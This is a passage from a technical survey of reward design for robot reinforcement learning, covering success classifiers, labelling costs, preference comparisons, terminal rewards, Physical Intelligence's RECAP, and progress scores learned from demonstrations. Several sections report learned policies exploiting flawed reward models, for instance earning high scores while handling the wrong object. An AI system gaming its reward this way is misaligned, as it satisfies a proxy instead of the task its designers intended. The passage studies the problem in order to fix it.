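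Researchers still use this method. *PAKT* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks and gives a reward of 1 when p is above 0.85. *SymmGrid* (2026) gives SERL's threshold as 0.5 and calls a well-trained classifier crucial. The threshold matters because the classifier scores every image. If it wrongly accepts 1% of failure images, and its errors are independent, a failed attempt with 100 images has a 63% chance of receiving at least one false reward. A higher threshold prevents some false rewards but misses more real successes.

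A single image also doesn't show what happened before it was taken. Zhang and colleagues note that similar-looking images can therefore mean different things, as with a closed drawer that may or may not contain the cup.

### What the labels cost

Suppose the drawer robot makes 200 attempts and records 500 images in each, at ten images a second. That gives 100,000 images from 2.8 hours of practice. Singh and colleagues likewise say that a typical training run involves tens or even hundreds of thousands of images. The table assumes that a person needs two seconds to label an image and can sketch scores for 300 images a minute.

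| Method | What people label | Their time |
|---|---|---|
| Marking every image separately | 100,000 images | 56 hours |
| Drawing a curve for every attempt | 200 videos | 5.6 hours |
| Live approval throughout | 200 attempts in real time | 2.8 hours |
| Classifier, as in HIL-SERL | 1,200 images from steering the robot | about 5 minutes |
| Classifier with later questions, as in Singh and colleagues | 80 success images and 75 answers | about 5 minutes, plus taking the 80 images |

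Marking whole stretches of video saves much of this time. *RoboCat* (2023), on a robot agent trained for many tasks, relies on a finished task almost always staying finished at the next moment. A person can therefore label all 500 images by marking the drawer task as complete at step 400. RoboCat's success detectors were only about 90% accurate, so people still judged the final results by eye.

Five minutes is not long for one task, but each new task needs a new classifier, and a new room may need one too. For 50 tasks in each of 20 kitchens, five minutes per combination comes to 83 hours, and someone has to steer the robot in every kitchen. The newer alternative is to train one model for many tasks, as Chen (2026) did in *RoboJev* using 52,598 recorded attempts. Judging a thousand attempts with this model costs about $0.19, excluding video processing, and it was right on 93.3% of 135 clearly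 labelled attempts contributed by the community.

### Images unlike the labelled ones

A classifier can use anything that separates the success images from the failure images. Suppose someone labels images of the drawer from one session, and the arm has moved away from the drawer in every success image but is still reaching in every failure image. The arm's position then predicts the labels as well as the cup's position does. If the person collected the successes last, the evening light might predict them too. Testing the classifier on other images from the same session wouldn't reveal whether it relies on the arm or the light, because those images have the same pattern.

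Training the policy makes such errors more common, because it also favours high-scoring movements that lead to images unlike any people labelled. Singh and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to train real robots to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. All three policies failed in every test attempt.

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, measured how classifiers perform when the scene changes. A robot inserted gears of three sizes into a fixture or removed them, and people labelled the images from 101,789 demonstrations. Each of the six tasks had its own classifier, and an attempt counted as successful if the classifier labelled the first image a failure and the last a success. The researchers then tested these classifiers, without retraining, on images from a camera behind the fixture and on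 scenes with two extra pegs and a board.

| Task | Usual view | Back camera | Extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert small gear | 98.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| Insert medium gear | 98.4% | 53.1% | 85.0% |
| Insert large gear | 99.1% | 50.9% | 71.8% |
| Remove small gear | 97.3% | 85.8% | 93.6% |
| Remove medium gear | 98.7% | 53.8% | 93.8% |
| Remove large gear | 98.4% | 72.8% | 92.4% |

These figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. Guessing gives 50%, so three of the classifiers were almost useless with the back camera. Balanced accuracy doesn't give the rates of false positives and missed successes separately, but it does determine their sum. For the large gear seen from behind, the two rates add up to 98%. The classifier might have accepted nearly every failure, rejected nearly every success or done some of both,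 and none of these would make a usable reward.

The figures for the usual view are inflated because that test included the training attempts, but this probably doesn't explain drops as large as 48 points. The drops also occurred even though the training included artificially altered images. Du and colleagues didn't test a change of lighting. They also trained Flamingo, a vision-language model, on the same labels. It lost less than eight points with the back camera, but it had started lower, especially on removing gears.

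Two more recent papers directly examine false rewards from general reward models. *Robometer* (2026) counted many false positives from RoboReward, which often gave its top score when the robot was handling the wrong object. In *CriticHack* (2026), training on learned visual rewards in a drawer task made the robot succeed more often but also choose the wrong object more often.

### When people disagree

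Another problem is that annotators disagree. Du and colleagues asked people to judge tasks in a simulated household, such as arranging toys in a row. Human judgements reached a balanced accuracy of only about 88% because the raters disagreed. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote and took the median of the times when raters first saw success.

More raters can reduce this kind of noise, but they don't help the classifier with a new camera position. Even if everyone agrees on every label from the front camera, the classifier still has no examples from the back. It needs labels from more varied scenes, or a network that already recognises objects from many angles.

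### Correcting the classifier during practice

To save labels, Singh and colleagues had the robot ask people about only the highest-scoring image since its previous question, which came to between 25 and 75 questions in each training run. If the image shows success, the classifier gains a useful example, and if it doesn't, the answer corrects an error that the policy could exploit. They found that asking only about images where the classifier was unsure, with p near 0.5, didn't work very well. An image wrongly classified as success may have a p of 0.99, so the robot would never ask about it.

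Another method, VICE, needs no extra answers from people. It adds the images that the policy produces to the classifier's training data and labels them all as failures. If the classifier wrongly scores one of these images as a success, training on it as a failure lowers its score. SERL includes VICE as an option.

Singh and colleagues compared these methods on their three real tasks, starting from 80 success images for each and testing each policy ten times:

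| Method | Mug on coaster | Cloth over box | Book on shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions about the highest-scoring images | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Policy's images as failures (VICE) | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The combination worked much better than either method alone, though the policies were trained and tested in the same scene. The experiment is good evidence that these corrections can stop a policy from exploiting a classifier in one scene, but it doesn't test whether the classifier would work in another room.

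VICE also labels the policy's successes as failures. As the policy improves, the cup's position becomes less useful for telling the example images from the policy's. The classifier can then separate them only by irrelevant details.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, demonstrated this problem in simulation with a closely related method. Its classifier learns to tell the policy's images apart from images in 100 human demonstrations. In one task, where a robot had to lift a red block, the best return was about 165 out of a possible 200, but adding two irrelevant blocks to the scene reduced it to about 30. The classifier had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration. The policy did much better when the robot's practice started with the blocks in those same positions. The classifier also rejected 25 new human demonstrations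 as if the policy had produced them. In another test, performance fell when the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations.

Their remedy has two parts. They stop each attempt soon after it begins to look successful, so that few real successes enter the data as failures. The 30 points above already include this step. They also take the first ten images of each demonstration and each attempt, when the robot has hardly started the task, and penalise the classifier if it can tell the two groups apart. Both parts together gave a return of about 180 with the extra blocks. The early images only show differences present at the start, so they wouldn't help if the light changed halfway through an attempt.

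### Comparing two attempts

People can also watch two attempts and choose the better one, which avoids the need for a common scale. A network gives each attempt a score r, and the usual model of the choice is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

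A single choice between two attempts can be ambiguous. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a robot that has to move toast onto a plate with a spatula. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. In their method, people compare attempts separately on qualities such as speed, smoothness, hygiene and damage. For the toast task, people named the qualities themselves and used 41 different labels across 295 pairs of attempts.

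One reward model takes the name of a quality and the camera images, and scores the attempt on that quality. The policy trains with these scores written into its instructions, so an operator can later ask it for fast and careful behaviour. Torne and colleagues tested each method on a real robot 20 times per task:

| Training signal | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
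|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Demonstrations and successful attempts | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| One overall preference per pair | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Separate preferences | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The overall-preference method received about as many judgements as the separate one, except for the shorts, where matching the number would have cost too much, so most of the gain doesn't come from having more labels. Policies trained on success labels learned where the plates and cutlery belonged but often dropped the plates. The robot learned to put them down gently from comparisons of carefulness. As it got better at folding shorts, people shifted from judging whether each fold happened to judging wrinkles and alignment.

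Separate preferences had a smaller advantage in a simulated task of placing two objects in order. Their success rate was 0.84, compared with 0.79 for overall preferences, a difference within the margin of error. Cloning had a success rate of 0.04, so comparing attempts mattered far more in this task than splitting the comparison into qualities.

Comparisons still take a lot of human time. The four real tasks needed between 239 and 325 pairs each. People gave each separate judgement about 1.85 times as fast as an overall one, because they could answer several questions after watching a pair once. But each pair needed five answers, so it took about 2.7 times as long as an overall judgement. Singh and colleagues point out that all the attempts may be equally bad early in training, which makes it difficult to choose between them.

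Torne and colleagues varied where the objects started but kept the same cameras. Their reward model learns from images of a particular workspace, so comparing attempts doesn't by itself make the reward reliable when the camera position or lighting changes.

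## Rewarding only the final outcome

Someone watching the drawer robot practise can wait until the end of each attempt and check only whether the drawer is closed with the cup inside. The robot then receives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and it receives 0 at every earlier step. At two seconds per check, judging 200 attempts takes less than seven minutes, while marking every image from those attempts would take 56 hours.

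Success is usually easier to define than progress. Most people would agree on whether a cup has been put away, but it's hard to say whether a robot holding it above a half-open drawer is 40% or 60% done. A terminal reward also prevents the robot from accumulating reward without finishing the task. Holding the cup in the air until time runs out, which scored highest under the badly weighted formula, scores 0. In HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues rewarded only success, apart from a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements. They considered intermediate rewards slow to design, specific to each task and sometimes infeasible.

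A terminal reward can still be wrong, as the reward for a closed drawer was, so the final check has to cover the whole goal. A plain success-or-failure reward also gives attempts that barely succeed the same reward as efficient ones. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) gives this as the reason that training on such a reward did not converge reliably in its simulated tasks when the object's starting position varied.

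### How rare success can be

A robot that never succeeds gets no terminal reward. If a task has ten stages and the robot completes each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰. The table is based on five minutes per attempt and excludes the time needed to reset the scene.

| Success at each stage | Success at the whole task | Attempts per success | Robot time per success |
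|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,024 | 85 hours |
| 70% | 2.8% | 35 | 3 hours |
| 80% | 10.7% | 9 | 47 minutes |
| 90% | 34.9% | 3 | 14 minutes |

A robot whose success rate rises from 50% to 70% at every stage of a ten-stage task still has a 56% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row. Those failures all receive the same reward, so the learning algorithm does not reinforce an attempt that reached the ninth stage any more than one that failed at the first.

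Experiments with language models show that learning from outcome rewards can depend on whether the starting model already succeeds sometimes. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a path-finding puzzle that the starting model never solved, and none of them earned any reward. Two of the methods estimated the value of intermediate steps by continuing from those steps and checking the outcome, so they had no successes to learn from either. On an easier version, which the starting model solved about 20% of the time, all four methods learned to solve the puzzle.

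*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) gives a more extreme example from a navigation task. A model that chooses correctly 10% of the time completes a ten-step route about once in ten billion tries. Reinforcement learning also failed in that study without the supervised training that normally came first.

Luo and colleagues measured the same dependence on real robots by removing the human help from HIL-SERL:

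| Human help during training | Insert memory card | Assemble car dashboard | Flip object in pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| The full HIL-SERL method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full method normally starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person takes control when the robot gets stuck or is about to fail. In the dashboard task, where two arms must work together to grasp, lift and fit the dashboard, ten times the usual number of demonstrations could not make up for the lack of those corrections.

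### Finding the action that caused a failure

Even when the robot occasionally succeeds, the algorithm still has to work out which actions determined the outcome (the credit assignment problem). At 50 control steps a second, a 200-second attempt to make espresso contains 10,000 steps, and the person supplies one label for all of them.

In Physical Intelligence's espresso example, the robot grasps the portafilter awkwardly and later fails to insert it. In between, it may grind and tamp the coffee correctly. If training discouraged every action in the failed attempt, it would discourage the good tamping along with the bad grasp. Copying only successful attempts would also copy any fumbling that the robot had recovered from. These errors can average out over many attempts, because good tamping occurs in successes too, but a physical robot can't make unlimited attempts.

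A value function can judge the grasp separately from the later steps, but it first has to learn how early situations relate to final outcomes. Temporal-difference learning does this by adjusting the value of each situation towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation. In its simplest form, each update carries a terminal reward back by one decision, so the reward may take hundreds of updates to reach an early grasp. The other approach waits until the attempt ends, then trains the value function on the return that followed each situation. Every image then gets a training target immediately, but chance events later in the attempt also affect that target.

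### RECAP's reward and value function

Physical Intelligence's laundry-folding system, π*0.6, uses the second approach. It is trained with a method called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Amin and colleagues released it in November 2025 and presented it at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026.

The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Before any practice, it trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks on many robots, then on demonstrations of the target task. Each round of RECAP has three steps:

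1. The robot practises, and a person labels each attempt as a success or failure.
2. The value function trains on all the data collected for the task so far.
3. The policy trains on the same data, using the value function to tell better actions from worse ones.

The reward is −1 at every step before the last. The last step earns 0 if the attempt succeeded and −C if it failed, where C is a large number. The robot receives a reward at every step, but the −1 doesn't depend on the scene, so the final success or failure label is still the only information about how well the robot did.

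Take one espresso attempt that succeeds after 150 seconds and another that fails when time runs out after 200 seconds, and let C be 10,000. Without discounting, the return from each moment to the end is:

| Moment | Success after 150 seconds | Failure after 200 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −7,500 | −20,000 |
| After 100 seconds | −2,500 | −15,000 |
| End | 0 | −10,000 |

After 100 seconds, the successful attempt still has 2,500 steps to go, so its return from that point is −2,500. A faster success would have a higher return, so clumsy and efficient successes no longer earn the same.

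C has to be large because the step penalty could otherwise make giving up score higher than finishing. If C were only 1,000, a robot that dropped the portafilter and ended the attempt after 20 seconds would get −2,000, far more than the −7,500 for making the espresso.

The value function is a smaller vision-language network that receives the robot's observations, including camera images, and the instruction. Amin and colleagues rescale returns for each task so that values lie between −1 and 0, where 0 means success, and divide this range into 201 bins. For each moment in a recorded attempt, the network outputs a probability for every bin, and training raises the probability of the bin that contains the actual return. The value is the probability-weighted average of the bins. If the range covers 10,000 steps and the bins are evenly spaced, neighbouring bins are 50 steps, or one second, apart.

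The network learns what usually followed similar situations in its data, which includes demonstrations and attempts by older policies. Its estimates therefore reflect that mixture of behaviour, which may do worse than the best policy could. Amin and colleagues accept this because they found the method simple and very reliable.

### From advantages to text tags

In practice rounds, RECAP calculates each advantage over 50 steps, or one second. It adds up the rewards for that second and the change in value:

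advantage = −50 + value one second later − value now

Suppose the robot grasps the portafilter 20 seconds into each attempt. Four times out of five the grasp is good, and the robot always succeeds 150 seconds into the attempt. The rest of the time the grasp is awkward, and the robot always fails when time runs out. The value just after the grasp is −6,500 if it was good and −19,000 if it was awkward. One second earlier, when either grasp could still happen, the value is −9,050. The good grasp therefore has an advantage of −50 − 6,500 + 9,050 = +2,500, and the awkward one has an advantage of −50 − 19,000 + 9,050 = −10,000.

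During the later struggle to lock the portafilter in, each second adds a penalty of 50 but also brings the end 50 steps closer, so the advantage is zero. The calculation therefore attributes the lost time to the grasp, not to the insertion. A real value function will be less exact. It can make this attribution correctly only if the cameras show the angle of the grasp and the data contains enough awkward grasps to show what they lead to.

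RECAP then reduces each advantage to a text tag in the policy's input, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to imitate every action, good or bad, given its tag. When the robot runs, the tag is always positive, so the policy produces the kind of action that the value function rated highly. The value function is no longer needed at this stage, so it adds no computation.

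Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold for a positive tag so that about 40% of the data from practice attempts counts as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10%, so that only the fastest progress counted as positive.

The method can also exaggerate the difference between tagged and untagged behaviour. If π(a | o) is the policy without a tag and π(a | o, positive) is the policy with a positive one, the robot can choose actions with probability proportional to

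π(a | o) × [π(a | o, positive) / π(a | o)]^β

When β is 1, this is the positively tagged policy. Suppose two grasps are equally common in all the data, but the first makes up 80% of the positive examples. The robot then chooses the first grasp 80% of the time when β is 1 and 94% of the time when β is 2. This calculation uses the policy both with and without the tag, so training leaves the tag out 30% of the time. High values of β can make the robot's motions too aggressive, and Amin and colleagues use values between 1.5 and 2.5 when sharpening helps. Choosing actions this way is guaranteed to improve on the old behaviour if the advantages are correct, but a learned value function only approximates them.

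During some practice attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake. RECAP tags all these corrections as positive, whatever the value function predicts. This lets people demonstrate a recovery the robot is unlikely to find by itself, but it also reinforces any poor correction. The robot's own attempts still matter, because operators can't easily improve details such as speed.

### What RECAP achieved

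Amin and colleagues say that the tasks take 5 to 15 minutes, although the time limits in their tests ranged from 200 to 600 seconds. They measured success rate and throughput, the number of successes per hour. The baseline was the same model trained on demonstrations of the task but without practice.

| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds, without corrections | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
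| Fold diverse laundry | 500 s | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, success about 90% for folding and labelling |

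Diverse laundry was the only task where success stayed below 90%. Training covered 11 kinds of item, but the test used the button-up shirt, one of the hardest. On the box task, throughput fell after the first round and rose only after the second, so one disappointing round doesn't mean the method has failed. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

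In another experiment, the researchers tried to stop the policy from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They laid the shirt on the table in a position that often led to this mistake, and counted only folds with the collar facing up as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues present this as learning from autonomous practice alone, but an appendix to their 2025 version lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so human help may have contributed.

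They also compared the text tags with two other ways of using the advantages, on T-shirts and shorts with the same data. Advantage-weighted regression copies recorded actions but gives little weight to those with low advantages. Its policy succeeded reasonably often but was much slower. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, directly raises the probability of good actions and limits how far each update can change the policy. It trained stably only under a tight limit and performed poorly. PPO normally collects fresh data as it learns, which would have required constant robot time, so this result is better evidence about reusing old robot data than about PPO in general.

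The results are strong evidence that success labels can improve a capable policy on long tasks. But people still judged every attempt, reset the scene and supplied many of the corrections. For each task, raters checked several criteria, such as the quality of a fold or damage to a box, and combined them into one label. RECAP also explores little by itself, because it relies on randomness in the policy and on corrections to produce new behaviour. It therefore can't reinforce a better technique that neither the robot nor an operator has tried.

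### Practising only the hardest part

An older way to manage long tasks is to divide them into short ones. In 2024, Luo and colleagues used HIL-SERL to train most of their policies in one to two and a half hours each, though one for fitting a timing belt took six. Successful attempts averaged 5.4 seconds, compared with 9.6 seconds for policies trained by imitation. They assembled a whole IKEA shelf by connecting three separately trained policies with scripted movements, which succeeded in all ten attempts, compared with one in ten for imitation. But each policy had its own success reward, so none had to learn from the outcome of the whole assembly.

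*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), also from Physical Intelligence, limits practice to one short part of a longer task. The robots installed screws, fastened zip ties, and plugged in chargers and Ethernet cables. The tasks lasted 30 to 120 seconds, but the difficult part lasted only 5 to 20. A large pretrained policy handled the easier parts. When the robot reached the difficult part, a person handed control to a small network, which learned to adjust the large policy's actions. The person then labelled the result as a success or failure.

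The large policy first trained on one to ten hours of demonstrations for each task. After 400 to 1,000 practice attempts, success at installing screws rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot did the difficult parts of the tasks up to three times as fast. It also learned, without any demonstration of it, to keep pressing and slightly wiggle an Ethernet plug that didn't go in at first. The original policy would back away and try again. Half of the robot's insertion attempts were faster than every human demonstration.

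HIL-SERL failed to learn the same Ethernet task effectively. It chooses a new action at every control step, and the difficult part of the task could contain hundreds of steps before the reward. Xu and colleagues instead have the policy choose ten steps at once, so 500 steps take only 50 decisions and the reward has fewer decisions to propagate through to reach the first action. In their tests, a version that chose single steps couldn't reliably match even the original policy, but it also used a different image encoder, so choosing ten steps at once may not explain the whole difference.

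*BEE* (2026) uses terminal rewards for two real tasks, plugging in a phone charger and hanging a snack on a rack. For a third, aligning a cloth with a target area, it uses a dense reward based on the increase in an alignment score computed from the camera image. An attempt succeeds when the area shared by the cloth and the target exceeds 85% of the area they cover together. A dense reward is relatively easy to provide for this task because a camera can measure partial alignment. This reward resembles a potential-based bonus, since moving the cloth away loses the reward gained by moving it closer.

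### When a terminal reward is enough

These results suggest that a terminal reward works best when the robot already succeeds fairly often. At a 20% success rate, ten successes take about 50 attempts, or about four hours at five minutes each. At one success in 1,024 attempts, ten successes take more than five weeks of uninterrupted practice. A designer can estimate this practice time before training begins, though the 20% rate in the path-finding puzzle and the screw task isn't a general threshold.

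A robot with a lower success rate needs help to reach its first successes. HIL-SERL and RECAP provide this help through demonstrations and corrections. In *Reflection-Based Task Adaptation for Self-Improving VLA* (2025), a vision-language model simplifies the task whenever the success rate falls below a threshold, and the policy also learns from successes on the easier version. In the drawer task, for example, the robot might start with the drawer already open and the cup in its gripper.

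The outcome must also be clear at the end, and a person or system must judge it reliably and reset the scene. A factory station that assembles the same box all day may meet these conditions. A home where the robot gets a new task every few minutes is harder, because each task needs its own practice and labels. Without enough early successes, training may barely improve the policy, as happened in a simulated comparison on long tasks.

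### A value function as a progress estimate

RECAP's value function learns to estimate progress from images without progress labels. Amin and colleagues show that its predictions rise as the robot gets closer to finishing and stay flat when little is happening. In one laundry attempt, the value dropped when an arm swung up and crumpled a folded shirt, then rose again as the robot recovered.

*GR-RL* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared such a value function with a simpler progress score. A ByteDance robot had to thread a shoelace through the correct eyelet and put the lace down on the table, and it received a reward of 1 only when it had done both. Most demonstrations succeeded, so the researchers created failed attempts by cutting copies of the recordings at the moments when the operator had to retry. The value function learned from both the successes and these failures, and gave a score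 between 0 and 1.

The simpler score was trained only on successful recordings to predict how much of the recording had passed, so the target for an image halfway through was 0.5. It gave reasonable results when everything went well, but it often didn't detect failures of a few millimetres, such as the lace just missing the eyelet. The value function dropped at these mistakes. It also rose sharply when the robot deliberately put the lace down to get a better grip, while the simpler score hardly changed.

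These values were hard to learn from a terminal reward, though. When Li and colleagues trained an ordinary value function, which outputs a single unbounded number, it greatly overestimated them, especially early in the task. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into bins, much as RECAP does, gave more sensible estimates.

Their full method raised success from 45.7% to 83.3%, but much of the gain came before the robot practised. Removing parts of the demonstrations where the value fell brought success to 61.6%, and adding mirror-image copies brought it to 72.7%. Practice with the terminal reward added the rest, though success dropped at first before recovering. The researchers acknowledge that sparse, noisy rewards can make the policy's behaviour drift.

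A value function also differs slightly from a measure of how much of the task is complete. If the robot has folded most of a shirt but nearly always ruins the last fold, the value is low even though little work remains. After the robot learns that fold, the same image should receive a higher value, so the value function has to be retrained as the policy improves. Training the value function also requires examples of failure, which successful demonstrations don't provide unless someone marks the mistakes within them.

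## Learning a progress score from demonstrations of a task

GR-RL's simpler progress score needed only successful recordings, but it missed failures caused by errors of a few millimetres. Several newer methods also start from successful demonstrations and are meant to produce a more reliable score.

These methods label frames automatically by their position in time, because later frames in a successful demonstration are usually nearer the goal. If the demonstration has T frames, frame t gets the label t/T. A network that learns to predict these labels from images gives a score at every step, so nobody has to measure the drawer's position, choose weights or score images by hand. The labels don't depend on the robot's actions, so videos of people can also serve as training data. But the quality of the labels depends on the assumption, stated in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, that progress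 is sufficiently correlated with time.

### Distance to a picture of the goal

An early method, VIP, used the order of frames to learn a reward from videos of people. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained it on part of Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities, without labels or robot data. The network φ turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers. To set a task, someone supplies a picture g of the finished result. The reward for a step from image o to the next image o′ is the reduction in distance to that picture:

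reward = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(o′) − φ(g)‖

If the distance falls from 5.0 to 4.8, the robot earns 0.2, and it loses the 0.2 again if it undoes the step.

These distances measure progress only if they reflect how many steps remain. VIP trains on random clips from the videos and treats the last frame of each as the goal. Every step before the goal has a reward of −1, so the value of a frame is minus the (discounted) number of steps left. VIP uses the negative distance between the frame's embedding and the goal's as this value, and training makes it consistent from each frame to the next.

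Ma and colleagues tested the reward on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each from three camera angles. A planner that tried action sequences in the simulator and kept those with high VIP rewards solved about 30% of the tasks, and a longer search raised this to 44%. With rewards from other pretrained image networks, a longer search often made the results worse, because it found images that scored well without showing progress on the task. A real robot trained by cloning weighted by VIP's reward folded a towel in nine of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for plain cloning with the same image network. These policies learned from about 20 demonstrations, but VIP itself needed the large video collection. When the researchers trained VIP on the demonstrations alone, the robot failed every time.

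Measuring distance to a goal picture works poorly for the drawer task. The picture of the closed drawer looks almost the same as the starting scene, so the distance is close to zero before the robot moves.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, also found a flaw in the training objective that VIP's code uses. For a chain of N steps, they constructed distances that give a loss of 1 − γᴺc, where c is the overall scale of the distances. Training can therefore lower the loss without limit by scaling up every distance, which doesn't order the images any better. In practice, they saw VIP learn sensible distances, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

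### Playing demonstrations backwards

An instruction in words can replace the goal picture. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that takes an instruction and the video so far and outputs a progress score. If the video is a demonstration that matches the instruction, the target at frame t is t/T. If it shows some other task, the target is 0 at every frame, so the network can't predict the score from the video alone.

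A network trained only on successes might still learn that scores always go up. The researchers therefore made examples of lost progress by playing part of a demonstration backwards. They pick a random frame i, keep the video up to that point, and add the preceding k frames in reverse order. After j reversed frames, the target is (i − j)/T, where T is the number of frames in the demonstration. With T = 100, i = 60 and k = 20, the target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. If the reversal begins just after the gripper closes on a cup, the clip looks like a robot grasping the cup and then dropping it.

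Some reversed clips show things that can't happen, such as an object rising into the gripper. Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that this does no harm because the robot will never produce such videos. But Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that implausible failures can introduce artefacts for a policy to exploit. Reversal also covers only some failures. For example, a cup rolling off the table doesn't look like any part of a successful demonstration played backwards.

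Another shortcut is to count frames, since t/T rises steadily in every demonstration. ReWiND marks only the position of the first frame, which makes counting harder. Marking every position instead raised the correlation between score and time on unfamiliar demonstrations from 0.79 to 0.85, but it made the model worse at ranking the robot's own attempts, which don't progress so steadily.

That ranking test used 17 tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, that were absent from the training data. For each task, the model had to rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, where a correlation of 1 means the right order:

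| Reward model | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.82 |
| ReWiND with every frame position marked | 0.71 |
| ReWiND without reversed clips | 0.56 |
| LIV, an image-and-text model tuned on the same demonstrations | 0.47 |

The reversed clips made a large difference and required no extra recordings. ReWiND trained on about five demonstrations for each of 20 tasks in the simulator, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open-X, a public collection of robot data. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with its reward raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person still signalled each success, which gave the robot a bonus and ended the attempt. The score also failed to track progress in a successful demonstration in which the arms passed a sponge between them and scrubbed a plate. The researchers suspect that the hidden sponge, the camera angle and a lack of two-armed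 recordings in Open-X caused this.

### Judging the change between two frames

TimeRewarder predicts how much progress lies between two frames, without an instruction or a goal picture. For frames u and v of a demonstration, the target is

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

In a 101-frame video, the target is 0.4 for going from frame 20 to frame 60 and −0.4 for going from frame 60 to frame 20. The reversed pairs serve the same purpose as ReWiND's reversed clips. Training uses short gaps more often, choosing each gap with a probability inversely proportional to its length, because the robot's reward at each step of practice is the predicted change between neighbouring frames. The robot should therefore receive no reward for repeated hovering.

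Liu and colleagues gave the model 100 videos for each of ten Meta-World tasks and used its reward together with a success signal. This gave the best results on nine of the ten tasks and also beat the benchmark's hand-written dense reward on nine. They think the hand-written rewards gave too little guidance on what the gripper should do before it touches an object. Without the reversed pairs, success dropped sharply in two tasks where the robot often fails to grasp the object, because the model scored failed grasps as partial progress.

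In one failed attempt, the robot made the motions of opening a window without touching the handle. VIP and another time-based method scored this as progress, while TimeRewarder's score rose only when the gripper moved the window. This is one selected example, but a policy would learn to exploit this kind of error.

Without the success signal, however, the robot learned parts of some tasks but never completed a task within 200,000 steps. The progress reward helped the robot find success but couldn't replace the success signal, at least in such short training. The model also handles back-and-forth movement poorly. A hand reaching for a drawer can look identical to one withdrawing at the end, so the model averages their progress scores.

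Videos of people helped when robot videos were scarce. In three tasks, combining a single simulated robot video with 20 real-world videos of people doing the task worked much better than using either source alone. *RARM* (2026) also derives a progress reward from a single reference demonstration, by comparing it with short clips of the robot's attempt. That comparison can be unreliable when the camera or scene changes a lot, or when the task has repeated stages.

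### The same shirt with different labels

Time labels work reasonably well for short tasks that always take about the same time, such as picking up a cup. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) explains why these labels fail for folding a T-shirt. One shirt lands almost flat and needs a single tug, while another lands in a heap and takes many attempts to spread out. As a result, the same flattened shirt can get any label from 0.2 to 0.8.

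If the same picture is labeled 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half, the network's prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.5, which is off by 0.3 each time. More demonstrations won't help, because the disagreement is in the labels. Time labels also count pauses as progress. If the operator stops for ten seconds, the label keeps rising even though nothing on the table has changed.

SARM addresses this problem by having people label the stages of the task in each recording. The researchers first write a fixed list of stages. Annotators then watch the video from the overhead camera and note the first and last frame of each stage. The researchers discard recordings that lack a stage or contain serious mistakes, such as the arm hitting the table hard.

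Each stage then gets its average share of the task. If stage k lasts L(i,k) frames in demonstration i, which has T(i) frames in total, its share over M demonstrations is

α(k) = [L(1,k)/T(1) + … + L(M,k)/T(M)] / M

Let P(k) be the sum of the shares of the first k stages, with P(0) = 0. A frame t in stage k, which runs from frame s to frame e, gets the label

y(t) = P(k−1) + α(k) × (t − s)/(e − s)

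Progress therefore rises in a straight line within each stage and has the same value at each boundary in every demonstration.

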